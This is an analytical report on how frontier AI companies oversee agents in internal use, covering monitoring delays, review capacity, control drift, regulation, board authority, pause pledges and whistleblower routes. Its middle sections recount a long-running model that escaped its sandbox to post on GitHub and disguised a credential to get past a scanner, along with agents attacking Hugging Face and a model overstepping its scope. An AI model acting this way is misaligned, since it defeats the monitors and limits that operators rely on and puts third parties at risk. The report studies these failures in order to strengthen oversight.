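One unsafe control action in the study is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has already done harm. The order could be late because approval takes too long or the warning sits in a queue, even if every part of the system is working as its designers intended.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, rated how serious any problem was and alerted staff. Carlucci and colleagues say it covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. They describe the remainder as concentrated in unusual or local set-ups, so it may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

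Suppose a review arrives 30 minutes after each of an agent's sessions ends. The agent makes a change every two minutes and starts its next task without waiting for the review. If it makes a harmful change at the very end of a session, 15 further changes can land before the review arrives, and some may depend on the harmful one. If it makes the harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, 225 further changes can land before the review.

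Shutting down the agent may not be enough by then. In some of the study's scenarios, automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, or the agent has started other processes that keep running without it.

The example leaves out the human review that companies normally require before code joins the shared codebase, so many of the 15 changes would still be waiting for approval. The delay matters most for actions that take effect immediately, such as running a command on a live system. The delay also weakens code review, because the monitor's risk score can arrive after a colleague has approved the change, as Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* explains.

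Review capacity is a separate limit. At Anthropic, people review roughly 30 summaries of suspicious activity a week. OpenAI's monitoring passed on about 1,000 moderately serious cases over five months, or around 46 a week. In both companies, automated filters decide what people see. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter flags 3,000 cases a week and passes on the worst 30, so people see 1% of them. If agents do three times as much work and the number of reviewers stays the same, people see a third of 1%, and oversight depends even more on the filter picking the right cases. At OpenAI, agents' working time rose from less than people's to about three times people's within a few months.

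### The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew

Reviewing sessions after they end works worst for agents that run for days. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, got out of its sandbox and posted benchmark results on GitHub.

According to OpenAI's account of July 2026, the model had conflicting instructions. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met the same restriction.

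OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the idea, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The information was harmless, but if it had been a trade secret or a security flaw, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and said so both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable when the whole sequence was not.

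OpenAI found that its models failed to retain their instructions during long runs. Before restoring limited access, it trained the model to do this better, added new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The new monitor can pause a session in progress.

When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user probably knows the task better than anyone else, but also wants it finished. A second person would judge serious alerts more independently, though that would slow the task and give reviewers more work.

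OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. The second rating may be too low, because Dillon and Tinsley's work on near misses shows that managers tend to underrate a danger when luck has prevented the harm.

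OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. It published this statement on 20 July, the day its staff traced the Hugging Face breach to agents in a test that OpenAI had not been monitoring.

The episode is good evidence that a company can pull a model back from internal use, whether or not its published policies name the person responsible. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because the test was small and OpenAI ran it itself.

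### Whether monitoring has become faster

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the stages of the monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes before a pause.

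The target is still 30 minutes, but under the August system the time runs from when a detector picks something up, rather than from the end of the interaction as in the March system. Detection can happen in the middle of a session. In the hypothetical eight-hour session, if the detectors react at once and staff use all the time they have, the agent makes 30 further changes before the pause instead of 225. The new target doesn't help with a harmful change at the very end of a short session, because the alert could still take 30 minutes.

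The August rules mainly cover training and testing. Among models in internal use, only Astra, the most capable, had to run under the new monitoring whenever it used tools, so the rules did not guarantee faster checks on every agent that staff use for everyday coding. OpenAI's November arrangement, however, includes live monitoring as one of the main protections for internal use. Monitors flagged the escape of September 2026, the only later case with public timings, within 15 minutes, but the model involved was in training.

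Monitoring has probably become faster where OpenAI considers the danger greatest, but a stated target doesn't show how long alerts take in practice.

A company can also slow the agent down. Carlucci and colleagues propose limiting an agent's speed or holding its output when it outpaces its monitors, until the checks catch up. In the hypothetical example, holding every change for 30 minutes would cut the number that take effect before the review from 15 to none, but it would also delay every harmless change. A sensible compromise would be to hold only changes that are hard to undo or that affect training, security or the monitors themselves.

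### How working controls wear down

The study's third method produced four patterns in which oversight gets worse although nothing breaks.

Several controls may loosen together. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while agents submit more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all: the wish to get work done, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent. Dung and Mai warned about this shared weakness, which here builds up over months.

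When staff start using a new model, the monitors are still tuned to the previous model's behaviour. Until someone adjusts them, they may miss behaviour that the previous model never showed.

Agents can also change the standard people judge them by. They write code, tests and documentation, which later agents read as examples and reviewers use as a guide to what is normal. If agents consistently overlook one kind of error, the tests they write may not catch it either.

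An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code is safe. Help Net Security's article says reviewers tend to do this, but Carlucci and colleagues inferred it from published descriptions of the process and did not observe any reviewers. A company could test it with little effort by planting faults in some changes and hiding the explanation from half of the reviewers.

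None of the four patterns requires a model with bad intentions. That makes them more plausible as everyday problems, but it also limits the method, which assumes that nobody is trying to get around the controls, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. They dropped two of their early ideas, including one about smuggling data out, which they found unrealistic given the controls they had assumed.

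Only the companies have the data to show whether drift is happening. OpenAI, for example, made its monitor for the long-running model deliberately cautious at first and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. OpenAI says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but outsiders can't verify that from the drop in interruptions, because a better-tuned monitor and a weakened one would both interrupt less often. OpenAI could show which it has by regularly staging bad actions and publishing how many the monitor catches.

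### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires developers to review safeguards and report on catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives the state a way to ask how companies oversee the AI agents their staff use. Delaney and colleagues explain that a developer's published plan must also cover the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. Risk summaries are due every three months by default, but developers may follow "another reasonable schedule" instead. The law also protects staff who report safety concerns.

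The law leaves the content of the summaries largely to the company. One developer could submit test results and counts of security incidents, and another a few paragraphs of general assurances. The European Union's voluntary code of practice is more specific in requiring companies that sign it to tell regulators how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

### What a risk report should contain

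Delaney and colleagues propose a common format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company would have to make a safety case for its internal use of a model. It would consider two sources of harm, the model acting on its own and an employee misusing it, and assess whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

| | The model acts on its own | An employee misuses the model |
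|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of its skill at hacking and AI research, and of whether it can hide its reasoning | How much more help it gives with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| Motive | Tests in which it seems to be unobserved, and records of cheating or unauthorised actions | Vetting procedures and breaches of security rules |
| Opportunity | Its permissions, how much of its code goes live without human review, and how many known bad actions the monitors catch | How many people have each kind of access, including to versions without safety filters |

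Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm will probably weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity depend on the company repeatedly attacking its own controls to see whether they hold. In the long run, safety will probably depend mostly on the model's motive, which is also the hardest of the three to measure because a model may behave well only while it believes someone is testing it.

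The reports should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Details of defences against insiders would go into a confidential annex, since those details could help a disloyal employee. A company would report every three months, and within 14 days if something seriously undermined its earlier argument for safety. On that timetable, a regulator could have learned about OpenAI's long-running model within about two weeks of a serious failure. The public learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and a confidential report would not have changed that.

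Delaney and colleagues propose asking whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk that public AI systems already pose. This helps a company focus on what is new, but it also means that the acceptable level of risk rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model. A public chatbot may be a fair baseline for the risk that an AI system helps someone with weapons, but it gives little guidance on sabotage by an agent that can edit its developer's training code.

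A company's description of its safeguards can also go out of date within a few months. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask regularly for operating figures, such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. The public would see totals or edited versions, and an auditor would get the full data in confidence. Delaney and colleagues caution that the usefulness of such reports depends on how well the regulator can assess them.

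## Who can stop a training run or a release

When a monitor or an employee finds a dangerous model, someone has to decide whether to stop the work. On-call staff at OpenAI faced that decision on 27 June 2026 and let a hacking test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test attacked Hugging Face. Companies' published rules mostly cover slower decisions by senior people about whether to release a model.

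### The path of a decision at OpenAI

Suppose evaluators at OpenAI find that a new model may be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, the finding would pass through four sets of people:

1. Staff compile one report on the model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
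3. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive names, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive holds most of the power and appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve for one year unless the chief executive reappoints them. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, so it will probably recommend a complete stop only as a last resort.

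The chief executive can approve a model's release without anyone else's agreement. Only the directors can stop a release over the chief executive's objection, and they must find out about it in time. They can demand information, but they would have to get it from the executives whose decision they are reviewing. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, whereas an employee at a high-reliability organisation could halt the work.

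The directors' committee has become more independent since OpenAI announced it in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four original members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance, which OpenAI accepted in its *Update on safety and security practices*. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release.

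OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised the US government on testing frontier models. Outsiders do not know whether the committee has ever used its main power, which is to hold up a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025.

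The rules on training are less detailed. If a model reaches the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had neared the Critical level for hacking. The advisory group reviews changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides on them. The chief executive can therefore end a halt by approving a new standard and judging that the company meets it, unless the directors object.

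The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 fill part of the gap, because they apply before a model leaves training. But OpenAI wrote only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the directors' committee. It did not specify when this review and oversight are required, or who makes the final decision on giving a model to staff.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

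Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the May 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether to continue training or release it. Read literally, this gave the officer something close to a veto. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was checking work that he helped to lead.

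The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that they would eventually choose a majority. They cannot stop a particular model. They could replace directors who kept approving dangerous models, but that would take time.

Anthropic's design also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company raised a record $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors who bought shares for the return may view a long halt differently from trustees who have no money at stake.

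Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, when a model came close to a dangerous capability, a plan for dealing with it would go for approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. The framework did not specify which of these had the final say. Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no non-profit or trust above it. According to the Wall Street Journal, its founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

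| Under the rules of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a deputy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule them | Board | Board, through its general powers | Not stated, but presumably Google's management |
| Who approves changes to the rules | Chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Trust | Not stated |

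Anthropic's executives had the least freedom to change the rules by themselves, but in February 2026 the company still weakened its promise to pause, presumably with the board's approval. Directors and trustees who share the executives' view of the race between companies may see no reason to resist them.

### Three lines of defence

Directors at all three companies depend on executives for much of what they know about danger. Many companies in other industries try to solve this problem with the three lines model, which Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applies to AI:

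- The first line consists of the teams that make and sell the product. They own the risks that their work creates. At an AI company, they include the researchers who train a model.
- The second line consists of teams that advise the product teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions, such as the safety, security and legal departments.
- The third line is internal audit, a unit that checks whether everybody else is managing risk properly. It reports to the board and is independent of senior management.

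Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance. Internal auditors normally examine how a company makes decisions and whether its controls work, so they do not need to repeat every test on an AI model.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an auditor could have compared a list of all OpenAI's tests with a list of the monitored ones and found that the hacking tests were missing from the second, without having to predict how the agents would behave.

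Research on other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Audit may not cause these benefits, because well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. The research also doesn't show whether auditors used to financial controls would notice a fault in a model's training.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down and depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Senior managers may also capture the auditors, for example by controlling their budget or promotion. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department changed its assumptions after a worrying stress test, which shows how a unit meant to check others can end up reassuring them.

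### Auditing a company that keeps changing

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss what to audit, who should do it, how often, and how much the auditors may see. They compare audits of the model, the technical systems around it and the company's decision-making.

| What the auditors examine | Example | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
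|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Whether monitoring and access controls work | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Decision-making | Whether warnings reach people who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Whether directors' beliefs match the technical risk | Slowly | High | Medium |

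These ratings are judgements, and events at OpenAI cast doubt on one of them. Gomez and colleagues expected findings about decision-making to stay accurate the longest because companies seldom change their governance. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI changed whom its safety teams report to, began rewriting its safety framework, added a member to the directors' safety committee and introduced reviews between stages. A June audit of its decision-making would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

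A yearly audit may be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between one annual audit and the next. More frequent audits would take more time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. A company could save some of that time by continuously checking simple facts, such as whether monitors are running, and once or twice a year reviewing how managers make decisions.

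Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Permanent employees are easier to trust with secrets, while outsiders depend less on management for their careers. Every auditor with access to code or model weights is another possible insider threat. A company can reduce this risk by limiting most auditors to documents and interviews and letting a few inspect sensitive systems under supervision.

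The European Union's code of practice gives companies a reason to consider an internal audit unit. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately, though that person need not be an internal auditor. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking companies' overall governance or their compliance with safety frameworks. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models, and security certificates covered only some of the rest.

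Even an excellent auditor can only tell the board that something is wrong. The directors then have to be willing to confront management and able to win if management resists.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with the board. They could legally do this because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company and had no duty to put investors' returns first.

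The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost control of the situation within days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Some employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

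WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate the dismissal, blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal was not about whether to release a particular model. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety has a serious problem even if no current product is dangerous.

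The directors also told staff and investors almost nothing about why they acted, so employees had little reason to side with them. A board with a documented case, perhaps from an independent auditor, might have kept more support.

The directors' committee at OpenAI can now delay a release, which is a milder step than dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in 2023. Most staff threatened to leave after that dismissal. They would be less likely to revolt over a delay, because they would keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. But the company depends on its employees more than on any committee, and a director considering a long delay may remember 2023 and worry that they will leave for a rival.

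### Safety teams closed and moved

Decisions about staff and computing power affect how likely a company is to find a reason to stop. The Preparedness Framework makes OpenAI's chief executive responsible for providing these resources.

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never received the promised share.

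When OpenAI closed the team after ten months, nobody was left to claim the rest of the promised computing power. OpenAI could fairly argue that the wording of its promise gave it four years to deliver. The promise would have been easier to check if the company had published how much computing power the team should get each quarter.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relayed a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told staff in a memo that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety.

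OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. This is plausible, because a safety team that works alongside the researchers can change how they train a model. If the team first sees the model a week before launch, it can do little except object.

In the three lines model, however, the teams that challenge researchers should be able to do so freely. If one manager is responsible for both research and safety, that manager may settle a disagreement between them without it reaching the chief executive or the board. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the move in a long series of departures and closures. The move cannot explain OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, which had mostly come in May, June and early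 July. It could make a similar failure more or less likely in future, depending on how Glaese handles bad news.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the outlet it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for each type of risk all reported to Jain.

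Both sides describe specialists who are each responsible for one type of risk, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. This affects who assesses the combined risk. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave the Preparedness team the job of evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. If several leaders now report separately, somebody still has to notice that a model which is slightly worrying in three areas may be very worrying overall. The July breach involved such a combination of hacking skill, coordination and disregard for limits.

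### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of a frontier company stopping a release late. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the plan because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns.

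The decision suggests that researchers' warnings can reach people with the authority to act, even after the company has merged the management of safety and research. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of one it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

It is unclear how much the formal structure contributed to the delay. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether Altman needed persuading, or whether the directors' committee took part. Stopping was also easier than usual because the company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and another model that ignored its limits could have done lasting damage to its reputation. In addition, GPT-6.1 Astra was, as its version number suggests, an update to an existing model, and holding back an update is probably less of a sacrifice than holding back a new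 generation.

Stopping a release would be harder if the model were clearly better than any rival's and nobody outside the company were watching. Even a short published account of the September decision would help outsiders judge whether the same people would stop that model too. The account could state who raised the concern, who made the decision, and what the model must do before OpenAI releases it.

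### Weakened pledges to pause

Companies once promised to stop when no one yet knew how much they would lose by stopping. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added an exception that let the company lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

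In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping while other developers continued might make the world less safe. If only careful developers stop, careless ones determine how fast AI advances. A company that has fallen behind also has less influence and cannot do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that its capability thresholds had been harder to measure than it expected, and that governments had been slow to regulate.

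This argument depends on how rivals respond. To use invented figures, suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 7.8%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 5.9%. To cancel out that benefit, each of the remaining three would have to become about a third more dangerous, with a risk of about 2.7%. To rely on this argument, Anthropic has to believe that its presence makes its rivals safer by at least as much as its own models add to the danger.

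A leading AI company that keeps developing its models may make its rivals safer. Other companies copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, and a leading company can show that a safeguard is affordable. But a strong competitor may also push its rivals to move faster. The belief that continuing improves safety is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and it is hard for anyone else to check.

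Critics also object that a promise to pause only when a company is well ahead would not apply in a close race. That is when a promise to pause is most useful, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one of them would ever have to stop. Each company would also judge for itself whether it had a significant lead.

Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from drift gives a mixed result when applied to Anthropic's revision. The company learned through safety work that thresholds are hard to measure, but the exemption for a company without a lead is about competition. Better measurement could have justified different thresholds without making the promise depend on rivals.

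According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that its panel included researchers who share that concern. This may have affected how harshly they judged the changes, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

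OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but safeguards across the industry can still weaken considerably if each company only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one.

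Companies have paused since February without a rule that clearly forced them to, so the headline of the news site Transformer's report that month on Anthropic's policy, "The end of voluntary pauses", went too far. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's stock market debut 11 days earlier may have made a delay easier to afford.

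Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a weaker safeguard than the 2023 promise, which tied a pause to whether Anthropic could follow its own procedures. Outsiders could at least ask whether it had followed them, but a change of belief is much harder to observe.

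InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI cited a halt in training as a decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. Amodei has gone further and called for rules that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Under such rules, a regulator could stop a training run or release even if the company's chief executive and board both wanted to continue.

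## How staff raise concerns and how incidents are reported

A chief executive, a board or a regulator can stop dangerous work only after hearing about it. The first person to notice is often an engineer or a tester, several steps below anyone with that power. If an engineer at OpenAI finds that colleagues skipped part of a dangerous-capability test before a launch, the engineer can tell a manager, use an internal hotline, try to reach the board, go to a regulator or speak publicly.

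### Managers, the hotline and the board

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026), staff should normally raise AI safety concerns in everyday working discussions first, since judging them takes a lot of context. This is sensible, because a manager may know that another team ran the part of a test that seems to be missing. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch date. Structural secrecy can also stop a concern from going further, if the manager does not know that a third team is relying on the full result to design its safeguards.

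If discussion fails, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs and that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance consults experts on the subject and may then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. But it reviews only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can treat the matter as a business decision and take no further action. This could happen even if the engineer is right about the skipped test, because the executives knew about it and accepted the risk.

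OpenAI commits to more when staff report misconduct than when they raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and in some cases it may check for retaliation after closing the investigation. For safety concerns, its policy sets no such deadlines, and OpenAI promises only to say when the review is over. An engineer who believed that colleagues had deliberately skipped the test might do better to report it as misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of AI safety policies.

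OpenAI's policy gives the engineer no stated way to take the concern straight to the directors, or to appeal if Compliance closes it. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, lists this among the remaining gaps in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), but still considers the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. As of January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing on whistleblowing.

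Fear of dismissal can stop a concern at any of these steps. OpenAI forbids retaliation, but American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. AIWI doubts that staff could enforce OpenAI's promise in court where no law backs it. It also cites research which found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Internal reporting could still be safer than going outside, because the figure doesn't account for how many whistleblowers choose each route. If 95% of them start by telling their employer, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean that they face less than half the risk of the rest.

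Anonymity protects staff less than it seems to, because the details of a report can help identify who wrote it. If only a dozen people knew that a test had been skipped, the company could narrow the source of an accurate report to those dozen.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Former employees can no longer be dismissed for raising concerns, but they may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

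Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Not having used the clause is only a partial defence, because such a threat works best when everyone keeps quiet and nobody has to enforce it. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

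The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all 13 as former OpenAI staff. In fact, four of the six anonymous signatories still worked there, and two of the named ones came from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to:

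- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Four months later, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) allowed staff to go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the anonymous line. AIWI objected to the legal department's role because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role instead, though AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is.

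OpenAI has gone furthest on the first request and has partly met the second. Staff remain least protected when they speak in public. The 2026 policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union explains that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or the danger is imminent.

### What California protects

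The policy leaves staff free to contact outside authorities without telling OpenAI. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes doing so safer for people with concerns about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported a suspected breach of the law to the government or to someone with authority over them. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, SB 53 extends protection to employees who report activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This addresses the signatories' complaint about dangers that break no law.

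Protection for internal reports matters because federal law does not always provide it. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect whistleblowers who report only to their employer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised California's SB 53 overall but welcomed its protection of internal reporting.

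The threshold for danger is high. In its framework for complying with the law, OpenAI refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and one skipped test might not be a specific danger on that scale. The engineer would probably have a stronger case by arguing that OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking its own published framework.

The extra protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across the skipped test by chance might have to rely on the general law. OpenAI does not limit who may use its anonymous line, and AIWI hopes other companies will do the same.

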